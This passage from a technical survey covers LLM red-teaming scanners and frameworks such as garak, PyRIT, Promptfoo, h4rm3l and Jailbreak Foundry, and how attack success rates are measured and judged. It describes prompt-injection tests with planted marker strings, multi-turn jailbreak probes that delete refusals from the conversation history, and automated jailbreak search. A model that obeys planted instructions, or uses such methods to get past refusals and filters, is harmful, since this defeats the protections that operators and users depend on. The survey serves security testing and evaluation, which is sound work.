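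This may affect published results. AVID (2026) lists two garak tests of Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2 that used the same judge. Strings planted among facts about the Eiffel Tower appeared in 41 of 256 outputs, while strings planted in text for translation into French appeared in 201 of 256. Kimi K2 may obey planted text more often when translating, or it may have translated faithfully and kept strings that were in the original. Somebody would have to read the outputs to tell.

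### From scores to a report

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of goals, that the judge marks as successful. For the bus report it is one summary in five, or 20%. garak's developers argue in garak's *Reporting* that this figure understates the risk, because an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. They therefore added hit@k, an estimate of the chance that at least one of k replies to the same input is a hit. If the target gave n replies and c of them were hits:

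hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. With one hit in five replies, hit@1 is 20%, hit@2 is 1 − 6/10, or 40%, and hit@5 is 100%. garak averages these figures over all the inputs. If the tester had used ten documents and all the summaries of the other nine had been clean, the ASR would be 2% but hit@5 would be 10%.

The developers' argument is right for someone who types jailbreaks into a chatbot and can retry repeatedly. It is weaker for someone who sends a company a hostile document and depends on an employee to summarise it. That attacker may get only one try per document, so hit@1 is probably a better measure of the real risk.

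When a probe has at least 30 results, garak also gives a confidence interval. The interval accounts for chance variation, and for the judge's mistakes if garak has that judge's error rates. Otherwise, garak calculates the interval as if the judge were always right.

The final report grades the target from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), once on its own results and once relative to other systems that the developers have recently tested. A model that leaks as often as the other systems gets an average relative grade, even if they all leak a lot. These comparisons are hard to reconcile with Derczynski and colleagues' view that nobody should treat garak's results as a benchmark. More helpfully, the report gives a group of probes its worst grade instead of an average, so good results can't hide a bad one.

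garak can also now produce the grid of attack strategies and failures that its developers once asked readers to imagine. Each row is an attack technique and each column is an "intent", a behaviour that the tester wants to try to elicit. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* explains that intents are there because the system around a model determines which behaviours are acceptable. A homework assistant and a tool for novelists could use the same techniques with different intents. The cells of the grid count judgements, though, so a reply that goes to two judges counts twice.

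### Probes that adapt to the target's replies

Many of garak's probes send a fixed list of inputs. Derczynski and colleagues consider this brittle, so they built a probe that holds a conversation with the target. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on dialogues in which people had got a model to produce toxic text, training it to write the human's next message. The probe uses this fine-tuned model to respond to each of the target's replies.

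In Derczynski and colleagues' test, the share of toxic replies ranged from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, an open model from Meta. GPT-4's share was 2.9%, but they used at most twenty conversations of five replies for each target, so GPT-4 gave about two more toxic replies than GPT-3.5. They couldn't get full results for Cohere's models because the company's service rejected so many of the toxic messages. The dialogues were also public, and developers had already used them to train models not to produce such text. To keep the attack model up to date, garak can retrain it on successful attempts from its own scans.

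Newer probes can build on a general template for multi-turn attacks. The probe sends an opening message, then writes a follow-up to each reply until a judge reports success, the probe's own stopping rule applies, or the conversation reaches a limit, which is ten calls by default. The probe can also edit the history, for example by deleting a refusal before trying again. This only works if the adapter sends the whole conversation each time, since an application that keeps the history on its own server will still have the refusal.

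The number of messages can multiply with each turn. If the tester wants five replies to each message and all of them differ, garak follows up each one separately. One opening message leads to five messages on the second turn, 25 on the third and nearly two million on the tenth. garak stops when it reaches a cap. Because it completes each turn in every conversation before starting the next turn, a capped run may try many short conversations and few long ones. An attack that needs eight turns could fail because the run stopped before the eighth.

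### PyRIT's attacks and stored conversations

PyRIT has similar parts, but it calls adapters "targets" and judges "scorers". "Converter" means the same as it does here. PyRIT's documentation also describes datasets, which hold the starting prompts, and attacks, which combine the other parts into a complete technique. Older scripts and articles call the attacks "orchestrators". A component called memory stores the conversations.

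Microsoft's developers rewrote large parts of PyRIT for version 0.10. Among other changes, they separated the objective (what the attacker wants) from the prompt (the text the tool sends), according to PyRIT's *Releases*. In the marker test, the objective is to obtain HERON-4417 and the prompt is the bus report with its planted request. A team can then try fifty differently worded reports for one objective without changing the scorer.

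The simplest PyRIT attack sends a list of prompts, sometimes after converting them. For a multi-turn attack, the tester adds a second language model, which receives the objective and the target's latest reply and writes the next message. In the marker test, this second model would read the summary without the marker and write another version of the report. The scorer checks each new summary, and the attack ends when the marker appears or the turn limit is reached.

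PyRIT's memory stores the messages in order, with their original and converted wording and their scores. Testers can label the messages, for example with the name of the operation. Release notes from before the rewrite, also under PyRIT's *Releases*, describe searching the stored prompts by label and exporting them with their scores. This is valuable in long projects, because a team that finds a scorer was faulty can rescore the stored conversations with a better one without attacking the target again.

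Scanners can also combine scorers. The Talk Python podcast episode *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT* gives the example of counting an attack as successful only if the target didn't refuse and a judge found violent content. A person can score the doubtful cases. The marker test needs only a string search.

PyRIT is a good choice for people who already know what they want to try. Microsoft's red team had used it in over 100 operations when the company described its design in 2024. However, testers have to write Python and decide which attack suits the target. Scripts for older versions could also stop working after the rewrite, so the developers promised to phase out old names more gradually in future. The same release laid the foundation for pyrit_scan, a command-line tool that automates red teaming. PyRIT is therefore becoming more like a scanner. Meanwhile, garak now has the multi-turn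 attacks that used to be PyRIT's speciality.

### Promptfoo's configuration file

In a Promptfoo configuration file, as in a Nuclei template, the developer mostly declares what to test and leaves the procedure to the tool. The file has a section for providers, which are Promptfoo's adapters, and another for tests. For the summariser, the developer would enter the application's address as the provider, give the bus report as the test input, and add an assertion that the output must not contain HERON-4417. Promptfoo then records each test's output and whether the assertion held.

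Promptfoo can also write the attacks. The developer describes the application's purpose in plain English and chooses from a list of plugins, each of which generates inputs for one kind of failure. Strategies then determine how the inputs reach the target. Some only encode the text, as a converter does, and others conduct a whole conversation with the target.

A configuration file is easy to keep beside the application's code, where colleagues can review it. An automated system can run the tests whenever someone changes the system prompt. Promptfoo also gets information from the description of the application's purpose about what the application should and shouldn't do, which a general probe lacks. But an incomplete description can leave gaps in the tests. If the developer forgets to mention that the summariser can send email, Promptfoo may not generate any attacks that try to make it do so.

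Generated inputs also make it harder to compare two versions of an application. If a new batch happens to be easier than the last, the application will seem to have improved. The developer can avoid this by saving the first batch and reusing it. Complicated procedures also don't fit well into a list of settings. To handle a login with several steps, for instance, the developer may have to write a program and refer to it in the file.

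The code is open source, but Agent Security Index notes that the free edition is limited to 10,000 probes a month. A developer who tests after every change could reach that limit fairly soon. If each reply counts as a probe, testing a hundred inputs with five replies each would reach it in 20 runs.

### How the parts compare with an exploit module

Much of a Metasploit module has an equivalent in these tools, but few of the equivalents do quite the same job.

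| In Metasploit | Nearest part of a scanner | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit for one vulnerability | Probe for one kind of failure | The failure may have many causes, and occurs in many products |
| Payload | The behaviour that the attack asks for | It is usually part of the same text as the attack |
| Encoder | Converter | The model may misunderstand the converted text |
| List of targets and versions | None | A hosted model can change without a new version number |
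| Session | The judge's score | The judge may be wrong, and the next reply may differ |

A tester usually can't separate a jailbreak into an exploit and a payload, because the harmful request is part of the text that has to get past the model's training. Two partial exceptions are garak's document tests, which store the planted instruction and the string separately, and PyRIT, which distinguishes the objective from the prompt. In both, a contributor can change the goal without rewriting the rest.

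But parts that are separate in the software may not be independent in their effects. A model that reveals a meaningless code may still refuse to reveal a customer's address, because the second request looks more harmful, so the tester has to repeat the test for every new goal. H D Moore's module for MS08-067 didn't have this problem, because Windows didn't block payloads according to how harmful they looked.

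Converters are less dependable than encoders because they rely on the model to decode the text, whereas a Metasploit encoder packs the payload with instructions that restore it exactly on the target machine. If an attack in an unusual encoding fails, the model may have resisted it or failed to decode it, so a weak model can look safer than a strong one on such a test.

Scanners also have no list of affected versions to match against, because companies change hosted models and system prompts without notice. The tester has to attack the summariser to find out whether it is currently vulnerable. The same probe therefore serves as both the check and the exploit in Metasploit, and testers need to date the result. Downloaded models are easier to track because their weights stay the same until somebody replaces the file.

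When the marker appears in a summary, the result is nearly as certain as a Metasploit session, because HERON-4417 is very unlikely to appear there by chance. The marker's absence is much weaker evidence. If the summariser leaks the marker 20% of the time, five summaries in a row will all be clean about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Most failures leave no marker, so a judge has to interpret the text.

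### Reaching a real application

Every example so far assumes a working adapter, but getting one to work can take a large part of a test. Geoff Walton, who tests applications for the security company TrustedSec, wrote a small tool called LLMHaxor in 2025 because the larger frameworks were slow to set up. He recalls that somebody had to write adapters before a tester could use PyRIT on a client's application. In *LLMHaxor Update*, Walton (2026) says he expected newer tools to make his own obsolete but still had "a lot of the same problems". He does think garak and similar scanners have made things a lot simpler, and that adjusting a template is now often enough.

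The remaining problems come mostly from ordinary web technology. An application may require a login and then recognise the user by a session. It may issue a temporary access token that the tester's tool has to send with each request and replace when it expires. garak's template has a place for a fixed key, but its documented settings don't cover logging in or renewing a token. A tester who needs either has to write a custom adapter.

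An expired token can also distort the results. Suppose the summariser's server starts answering every request with a message asking the user to log in again, in the field that normally holds the summary. The message doesn't contain HERON-4417, so the judge records a pass. Several hundred such passes would make the summariser look very secure. garak can exclude replies that it can't score, and the tester can set it to skip particular error codes, but neither measure catches an error that looks like a normal reply. Testers can detect this by mixing in ordinary documents and checking that real summaries come back.

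Incorrect message formats cause similar errors. Walton warns that the tester may then not be testing the intended layer. For example, a request might reach the model without passing through the application's filters, so the test would cover a system that no customer uses. Roman Lutz, one of PyRIT's developers, recommends testing through the interface that customers use, according to Talk Python. PyRIT can do this by controlling a web browser, but that method is slower than sending requests directly, and a redesign of the page can break the test.

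Version 0.9 of PyRIT began calculating the length of each web request automatically, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pyrit*. A web request often includes its own length, so a tester who copies one from a browser and replaces the text with a longer attack would otherwise send the wrong number. The server may then cut the message short or reject it.

Chat applications increasingly use WebSockets, connections that stay open so the answer can arrive piece by piece. LLMHaxor relies on a part of Burp Suite, a popular program for testing websites, that can send only ordinary web requests, so Walton had to add another program that collects the pieces and presents them as a single ordinary response. garak has had its own WebSocket adapter since version 0.14.1, according to AppSec Santa.

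Testers who work on clients' premises may have to use a machine the client provides, without internet access or permission to install software. Most frameworks need many other packages, and those that use an outside model as a judge also need a connection to it. Walton describes his own tool, LLMHaxor, as "uniquely suited" to these cases because it runs from the user's own folder with a small local model.

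Augustus, one of the newer scanners that Walton praises, avoids some of the installation trouble because it is a single compiled program. Its documentation uses garak's terms "probe", "detector" and "buff", so garak users can learn the tool quickly. But garak's modules are in Python and Augustus is in Go, so a probe written for one won't run in the other until somebody rewrites it.

Adapters are also difficult to share. Thousands of people can use a garak adapter for OpenAI's models, but an adapter for one company's summariser is useful only to people testing that summariser. A tester may be able to reuse every probe and judge in the library and still spend the first day getting the scanner to log in.

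People do the rest of the assessment. OWASP's red teaming manual of October 2026 sets out a procedure that begins with planning, reconnaissance and mapping the attack surface. In those phases, a tester would find out how the summariser handles logins and which tools it can use. The next phase is exploitation, which scanners automate best. After that come persistence (whether an attacker could keep a foothold), impact assessment, reporting and remediation. A scanner's logs help with the report, but somebody at the company still has to judge how serious a leaked system prompt would be and decide whether to change the prompt, the code or the model.

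## Attacks written as reusable modules and as programs

Researchers usually publish a new attack as a paper, sometimes with code, rather than as a module for a scanner such as garak. Anyone building a collection like Metasploit's must first put these attacks into a common form. Researchers have tried writing them as short programs that rewrite text and as modules that can contain any code as long as they meet a fixed contract.

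### Attacks as programs

*H4RM3L* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) introduced h4rm3l, a small programming language for jailbreaks. An attack in h4rm3l is a function that takes any request and returns a rewritten one, so a tester can change the request without changing the attack.

The language comes with a library of primitives, which are converters with adjustable settings. One primitive might encode the text, another might translate it or put it in a template. A program is a Python expression that chains primitives together. Here is a harmless chain in schematic notation:

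AddPrefix("Notice: ") → Uppercase() → Repeat(2)

If the input is "the bus leaves at nine", the first primitive returns "Notice: the bus leaves at nine". The second puts that in capitals, and the third writes it out twice. The order matters, because if the first two were swapped, only the first letter of "Notice" would be a capital. The same program works on any other sentence, and another researcher can rerun it or change one setting to see the effect. Even a library of 20 primitives allows 8,000 chains of three without any change to the settings.

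Two of the primitives are generic. One adds arbitrary text before or after the request, and the other runs an arbitrary Python function. Doumbouya and colleagues conclude that h4rm3l can express every attack on a model that people can reach only through prompts. This is true under their definition of an attack as a change to a prompt. It's less convincing for attacks that adapt to the target's replies, because a program normally finishes its message before the target has replied. A single primitive could hold a whole conversation, but the language would then add very little.

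h4rm3l programs can run any function, which also puts the tester at risk. When a language model writes the programs, they may contain code that nobody has read, so Doumbouya and colleagues advise running h4rm3l in an isolated sandbox.

### How h4rm3l searches for new attacks

The search starts from a pool of 22 known attacks written in h4rm3l. In each round, the software picks 15 programs from the pool and shows them to a language model, which writes 20 new ones. The software discards any that aren't valid and tries the rest on five requests from AdvBench, a public dataset of harmful requests. A judge decides which attempts succeeded. Programs that score above the pool's average join the pool.

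If the software always picked the highest-scoring examples, it might keep producing variations on one idea. The most efficient of the three selection methods therefore adds some randomness. It gives each program a selection probability, drawn at random from a beta distribution whose mean is the program's success rate, s. The variance of the draw works out as:

s(1 − s) ÷ (λt + 1)

Here t is the round number and λ is a constant that the user sets. In early rounds the variance is large, so a weak program has a fair chance of being selected. As t grows, the variance shrinks and the search concentrates on programs that have worked.

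Across six target models, the search produced 15,891 new attacks, of which 2,656 had estimated success rates of at least 40%. Many of these estimates are rough because they are based on only five requests. An attack that works half the time will succeed on all five about once in 32 tries, so in a search through thousands of programs, many will score too high by chance. Doumbouya and colleagues accepted this to save time, but used 50 requests when they compared the models. In that comparison, the highest success rate for each model ranged from 44% to 94%.

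The 44% result was for one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had noticed the harmful traffic and added filters to the researchers' account, so this result isn't comparable with those for other companies' models. Running the same programs from another account might have given a different result.

### Why ready-made transformations help

Doumbouya and colleagues also ran the search with only the two generic primitives. The 20 best attacks averaged a success rate under 70% after 80 rounds, while those from the full library had passed 80% by the tenth round. The restricted search could in principle have found the same attacks, since a supplied function can do anything the other primitives do.

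This is probably because the language model could call a ready-made primitive by name, whereas without one it had to write working code for the same transformation every time. Doumbouya and colleagues suspect that descriptive names also help by hinting at what a primitive is for, but they didn't rename any to test this. They made the comparison only against GPT-4o, and a model better at programming might need less help.

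Converters that people wrote for their own use also make automated searches more efficient, which is encouraging for anyone building a shared library. The finished programs are less reusable, because small changes to a program could greatly alter its success rate and the best attacks on one model rarely worked as well on others.

### Attacks as modules under a contract

Some attacks don't fit into a chain of text transformations. They may evolve a population of prompts over many generations, hold a conversation, or calculate an input from the model's weights. Modules can handle such attacks because the contract fixes only a module's interface.

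EasyJailbreak, released in 2024, was an early framework of this kind for jailbreaks. It put attacks and judges into one pipeline, and later developers compare their tools with it. *OpenRT* counts 11 attacks in EasyJailbreak, while *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) counts 12. Since the total can depend on whether variants are counted separately, the number of modules is a poor way to compare frameworks.

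OpenRT has six kinds of component: models, datasets, attacks, judges, evaluators that calculate the statistics, and an orchestrator that runs everything. To add an attack, a researcher writes it to fit a standard interface and registers it under a name. Users can then select it by name in a configuration file. Each attack returns the same kind of record, containing the original request, the final input, the reply, the conversation, the cost and whether the attack succeeded.

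The model interface includes calls that return gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. An attack can use these calls only on a model that runs locally. Two of OpenRT's 37 attacks depend on gradients, but its experiments gave attackers only ordinary access. Its results for multimodal models list the other 35 attacks.

TeleAI-Safety, by Chen and colleagues, also has modules for defences. It contains 19 attacks, 29 defences and 19 evaluation methods, so a researcher could in theory try 10,469 combinations on each model. Many of these won't work on a hosted model, even if the modules look interchangeable in a configuration file. A defence that paraphrases incoming messages can sit in front of any model, but one that changes token probabilities or retrains the model needs much deeper access.

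All three frameworks depend on people to add new attacks. An engineer has to read each paper, rewrite the method to fit the contract and check that it still works, which can take weeks or months.

### How Jailbreak Foundry turns a paper into a module

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) automates this job with a shared library, three AI agents that write the modules, and a harness that runs them.

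The library requires each module to declare its name, the paper it comes from and its parameters, with a type and default value for each parameter. The module must also have a function that takes a request and returns the text of the attack. The library supplies adapters, retries, logging and cost tracking. The harness turns the declared parameters into command-line options, so a user can configure an unfamiliar module much as they would in Metasploit.

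The first agent, the planner, reads the whole paper, including the appendices. It copies prompt templates word for word, lists the default settings, and matches each step of the attack to a part of the contract. If the researchers have released usable code, the planner uses it to settle whatever the paper leaves unclear.

A second agent, the coder, writes the module from this plan and the released code. Its instructions forbid it to read the paper or the other attacks in the library. The coder tests the module until it runs without errors on at least one example.

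The auditor then compares the module with the plan line by line, without running it. It accepts the module only if every required step is there and nothing extra changes how the attack behaves. Otherwise it sends the coder a list of corrections. This cycle ends when the auditor accepts the module or the system reaches a fixed number of rounds, so the final module can still have known faults.

The auditor doesn't read the paper either, so if the planner misses a step, the auditor may approve a module that follows the faulty plan. Fang and colleagues tested each agent's importance on three attacks. When they replaced the planner's model, Gemini 3 Pro, with Kimi K2.5, the success rate of the most complex attack fell from 100% to 46%. Removing the planner lowered it only to 94%. These are single runs, but they suggest that a bad plan can reduce the success rate more than having no plan.

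The agents also read papers and code from strangers, which exposes them to indirect prompt injection. Fang and colleagues recommend that future versions treat both as untrusted and inspect the code in a sandbox.

Writing a module took 28.2 minutes on average, with a range from 3 to 96. This includes the coder's own tests but not the final measurement of the module's success rate. In a sample of 12 attacks, the agents used about 3.9 million tokens per attack, though most of these were cached from earlier calls.

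### How closely the modules match the papers

Fang and colleagues reproduced 30 attacks, 22 with the help of released code and eight from their papers alone. For each, they chose a published result and matched its dataset, target model and judge as closely as they could. On average, the module's ASR was 0.26 percentage points higher than the published one.

That average looks almost perfect because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Regardless of direction, the mean gap is 5.7 points. Individual results range from 16 points below the published rate to 20 above it.

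Some of the printed gaps are also wrong. In three rows of the results, the gap doesn't match the two rates beside it:

| Published ASR | Reproduced ASR | Printed gap | Correct gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82.2% | 84.0% | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| 96.2% | 92.0% | −2.2 | −4.2 |
| 97.0% | 87.5% | −6.3 | −9.5 |

The mean of +0.26 is calculated correctly from the rates. The mean absolute gap of 5.7 matches the printed gaps, but these contain errors, and correcting them raises the mean to 5.9. Fang and colleagues count 16 modules above the published rate, but two of those match it exactly. These errors have little effect on the overall result.

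More importantly, if a module scored more than 10 points below the published rate, another agent looked for the cause and patched the module, and the system kept the patch unless it made the gap worse. Fang and colleagues report that the mean gap for the six modules treated this way went from −16.2 to −7.6 points, though the rates in the results table give a final gap of −5.7. Without the patches, the mean gap over all 30 attacks would have been roughly −1.5 to −1.8 points.

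Four modules beat the published rate by more than 10 points, and the rule didn't require anyone to investigate them. Fang and colleagues attribute the largest gains partly to stronger retries. If so, those modules are improved versions of the attacks, not exact copies. A mean of −1.8 would still be small, but the reported +0.26 partly results from correcting errors in only one direction.

Half of the attacks had published success rates above 90%. A module that lacks some detail of such an attack may still succeed almost every time, which makes it easier to match the published rate closely. Fang and colleagues recognise that such results can be uninformative, so they also compared four modules with the original code by hand. All four passed, scoring between 12 and 16 points out of 16 on eight criteria. In another check, they ran the original and new versions of one attack on three requests,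 and both versions succeeded on the same two. These checks are better evidence than similar success rates that the modules work like the originals, but they cover only a few of the attacks.

Even a perfect copy of an attack would rarely match the published success rate exactly. If the true rate is 86%, a rate measured on 50 requests has a standard error of about five percentage points, so many of the smaller gaps could be chance. Jailbreak Foundry seems good at quickly producing a working version of an attack, but a researcher who needs to reproduce a result to within a few points should still check the module by hand.

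### How much the original code helps

Fang and colleagues reproduced five of the attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the released code. The mean ASR was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, while the papers had reported 77.0%. Adding the code raised the ASR by between about five and nearly 49 percentage points. The gain was smallest for attacks that mostly fill in a template and generally larger for those with complicated supporting components.

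They chose some of the five modules because those had exceeded the published rates by the most, so the average benefit is probably smaller for other attacks. Still, modules with released code also did better across the 30 reproductions. The 22 with released code exceeded the published rates by 2.0 points on average, while the eight that the agents wrote from the paper alone fell short by 4.5.

A paper describing an attack often leaves out part of what makes it work, such as a default setting, the format of a reply or the number of retries. H D Moore found similar omissions in exploit code in 2003.

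### How much code the modules share

The original repositories for the 22 attacks with released code contained 22,714 lines, and the new modules contain 9,549, a reduction of 58%. Fang and colleagues also report that shared code makes up 82.5% of each module on average. They count the library's whole core of 2,014 lines as part of every module, however little of it the module uses, so this figure mostly reflects how short the modules are. A module with 101 lines of its own counts as 95% shared code, and one with 1,385 lines counts as 59%.

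Comparing the central logic of three attacks is more informative. Between the original code and the new module, it stayed at 18 lines in the first attack, fell from 218 to 202 in the second, and fell from 938 to 810 in the third. The attacks themselves hardly shrank, and most of the saving came from replacing each researcher's own code for sending requests, loading datasets and keeping logs. Metasploit's libraries save exploit writers the same kind of work. As in Metasploit, a developer who repairs a shared adapter repairs it for every module.

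### Thirty attacks on ten models

Because all the attacks used the same interface contract, Fang and colleagues could run them on ten models with the same dataset and judge. They discuss the mean success rates of the attacks on five of these models and give the full range for three of those five.

| Model | Mean ASR over 30 attacks | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 78.8% | 50% to 100% |
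| GPT-4o | 74.5% | Not stated |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.4% | Not stated |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% to 94% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 0% to 82% |

A large library is useful because success rates vary widely between attacks. Half of the attacks never worked on GPT-OSS-120B, and a tester who tried only a few could easily have missed the one that succeeded 82% of the time. In OpenRT's results, success rates for one model also ranged from 1.5% to 100% depending on the attack.

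The harness runs each attack with the settings from its own paper, so some send the target many more messages than others. Fang and colleagues measured token use separately and found that some of the most successful attacks were also among those that used the most tokens. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to newer models.

Frameworks also differ in how they count attacks that stop with an error. OpenRT records them as failures, while Jailbreak Foundry leaves them out of the calculation if the error was a failed call to a model. If 45 of 100 attempts succeed and ten stop because a model call fails, OpenRT would report an ASR of 45% and Jailbreak Foundry would report 50%. Two harnesses can therefore report different ASRs even when they run the same module and get the same replies.

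### What the contracts leave out

A contract makes some attacks easy to add and excludes others.

| Framework | What an attack produces | Can use the weights | Can use images | Covers tools and agent state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h4rm3l | A rewritten request | No | No | No |
| TeleAI-Safety | An adversarial prompt | Yes, for some attacks | No | No |
| OpenRT | A record of the input, reply and conversation | Yes, on local models | Yes | No |
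| Jailbreak Foundry | The text of the attack | No | No | No |

OpenRT lists "agent" among the kinds of interaction it supports. This refers to attacks in which several AI agents work together against a model, not to attacks on an agent with tools.

Fang and colleagues explain that extending the contract to attacks that use the model's weights would need new interfaces for gradients, and extending it to attacks that use images would need judges that can assess them. Their agents can't change the shared library, so an engineer still has to make these additions before the system can write modules of a new kind.

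Tools and agent state are probably harder to include. For example, a hidden line in a CV might make the recruiter's application send an email. These contracts have a place only for the hidden line. A module for this attack would also need to put the CV in the application's store, make the application read it, and check whether an email went out. It would then have to undo any changes before the next attempt, or they could affect the next result. Applications store documents and send email differently, so someone would have to rewrite much of this for each target.

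### Agents that assemble attacks from modules

A large library is hard to use well because somebody has to decide which modules suit the target. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (May 2026) describes an agent that makes these choices. All three authors work at Dreadnode, a security company, and using the agent requires access to the company's platform.

The library contains more than 45 attacks, 450 converters and 130 judges. Taking one of each already gives over 2.6 million combinations. After the operator describes a goal, the agent chooses the modules, writes a Python script that combines them, runs it and saves the results. The operator can inspect the script and run it again, or ask the agent to try a different attack on the same target without repeating the details.

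In a test on Meta's Llama Scout model, the agent ran 674 attacks covering 68 goals in about three hours, without anyone writing code. The paper presents this as a reduction from weeks to hours, but no human team was timed on the same task.

They also report a success rate of 85%, which corresponds to 573 "findings" from the 674 attacks. But only 401 attacks (59.5%) produced full jailbreaks, and another 20 produced partial ones. The remaining 152 findings match the number rated "low" in severity, so the 85% apparently includes attacks that the target model refused. Kimi K2 both wrote the attacks and judged the replies.

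The case study provides little evidence of how well the agent chooses attacks. Each of the three attack types reportedly succeeded at least 96% of the time, so almost any choice would have worked. Those figures are hard to reconcile with an overall success rate of 85%, unless they measure success per goal instead of per attack. The library includes modules for attacking tools and groups of agents, but the case study tested only a model's text replies.

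The paper also cites an analysis by Mulla and colleagues, two of whom are among the paper's own authors, of 214,271 attempts at 30 red-teaming challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. This supports automating attacks in general, but the analysis doesn't compare an agent's choice of modules with a person's. The paper's authors acknowledge that they haven't made this comparison either, which would require expert operators as a baseline. It would be most informative on a target that resists most of the library, where choosing the wrong module would affect the result.

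## Deciding whether an attack has succeeded

The success rate of Dreadnode's agent depends heavily on whether only full jailbreaks count as successes. Anyone who publishes an attack success rate (ASR) has to make choices like this one, and two rates are comparable only if the choices behind them match.

### What an attack success rate counts

An ASR can be a share of attempts or a share of goals, such as getting one particular forbidden answer. If a tester makes K attempts at each of n goals:

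- ASR per attempt = successful attempts ÷ (n × K)
- ASR per goal = goals with at least one successful attempt ÷ n

Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 64% of the time. The same attack on the same model therefore has an attack success rate (ASR) of 5% per attempt and about 64% per goal when each goal is attempted 20 times.

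This assumes that every goal is equally hard. Suppose instead that a tester pursues 100 goals with 20 attempts each, and that every attempt succeeds for five goals and fails for the other 95. The ASR per attempt is still 5%, but the ASR per goal is also 5%, and retrying gains the attacker nothing. A tester who records only the ASR per attempt can't tell these two situations apart.

### Retries and sampling settings

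Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found published comparisons that mix success rates for a single attempt with success rates for many attempts. In one, Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 89% for their own jailbreaking method and 31% for an established method, GCG, against the same Llama 2 model. For their own method, they collected 392 replies to each request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising, and judged only that one. GCG got a single reply per request. With 392 tries, even a request that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once about 98% of the time, so the two figures don't show which method is better.

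Huang and colleagues varied the model's sampling settings, which control how the software picks each token from the likely candidates. The best known is temperature, which makes the choice more random as it increases. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 replies per request at each setting. The attack success rate (ASR) for a single reply stayed at around 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once rose with temperature. Many requests became less likely to work on any one try, while others went from almost no chance of working to a small chance, which is enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

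They also sent Llama 2 a set of 160 unaltered requests, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply succeeded. In an earlier study with a slightly different judge, the best of 17 jailbreaking methods scored 88% on the same model. A new method's high ASR over many tries may therefore come mostly from the retries, and its inventors should show that it beats repeating the unaltered request.

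### When no attack succeeds

A tester who makes 60 independent attempts and sees no success might report an ASR of 0%. That is correct as a description of the test, but the true rate could easily be higher. The usual upper 95% bound is the rate p at which 60 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts, which also gives 5% here. So seeing no successes in 60 attempts doesn't rule out an attack that works 4% of the time, and such an attack would succeed against 56% of goals with 20 tries at each. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 attempts with no successes.

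The attempts also have to resemble the attacks the tester is worried about. Sixty replies to one hostile document reveal little about how the system would respond to a differently worded one, and an attacker who sees the first document fail will probably rewrite it.

### Refusal, compliance and useful content

Suppose a bakery tells its assistant never to reveal the recipe for its best-selling cake. An attacker asks for it and might get any of these replies:

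| Reply | Contains a refusal | Complies | Gives away the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it can't share the recipe | Yes | No | No |
| Agrees, but only says to mix the ingredients and bake them | No | Yes | No |
| Agrees and gives a detailed recipe that it has made up | No | Yes | No |
| Says it can't share the recipe, then lists the real quantities for "a similar cake" | Yes | In effect | Yes |

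If success means obtaining the recipe, a judge that looks only for refusals gets three of the four wrong.

The StrongREJECT evaluation (Souly and colleagues, 2024) is an early source for this distinction. According to *SceneJailEval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026), StrongREJECT measures how useful a reply is to an attacker by how clearly it refuses and how specific and credible it is. These criteria would catch the vague recipe. The invented one is harder to catch because it is specific and believable, and a judge who doesn't know the real recipe can't see that it's wrong.

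Studies since then suggest that such replies are common. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, cites research in which a large fraction of supposed jailbreaks contained invented or practically useless instructions. It also cites work on models that give deceptive answers that sound harmful enough to fool a classifier.

Jiang and colleagues object to judging every exchange by the same criteria, because accuracy matters for instructions but hate speech can do harm whether or not it is accurate. Their system sorts each exchange into one of 14 scenarios and applies criteria chosen for that scenario. A reply counts as a refusal only if it contains nothing an attacker could act on, so the bakery's fourth reply would not count. They measure performance with an F1 score, which combines a judge's false alarms and misses into one number with a maximum of 1. They report 0.917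 on their own dataset and 0.995 on an existing one. The first score is less impressive than it looks, because they labelled their dataset with scenario-specific rules much like the system's.

The right definition depends on the purpose of the test. A developer checking whether refusal training works should probably count the made-up recipe as a failure of the model, even though the bakery has lost nothing.

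For an attack to count as a success, the policy must also forbid the request. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly forbidden political requests from the earlier study against OpenAI's policy. They found that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A high ASR on requests like these mostly means that the model answered questions it was allowed to answer.

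### What different kinds of judge get wrong

| Judge | How it decides | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| String match | Searches for listed words, such as phrases of refusal | Ignores context, and misses anything phrased differently |
| Trained classifier | Applies patterns learned from labelled examples | Becomes unreliable on text unlike those examples |
| Language model | Reads the reply and follows written criteria | Misapplies the criteria, reacts to tone, and can be misled by instructions in the reply |
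| Human panel | Reads the reply and votes | Is slow and expensive, and splits on borderline cases |

*JailbreakBench* (2024) compared several automated judges on 200 prompts and replies, using the majority vote of three experts as the correct answer. The experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time. A string-matching rule agreed with the majority on only 56% of the examples. Llama Guard and the HarmBench classifier, both trained for the task, agreed with it on 72% and 78%. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, general language models given written criteria, did better than both.

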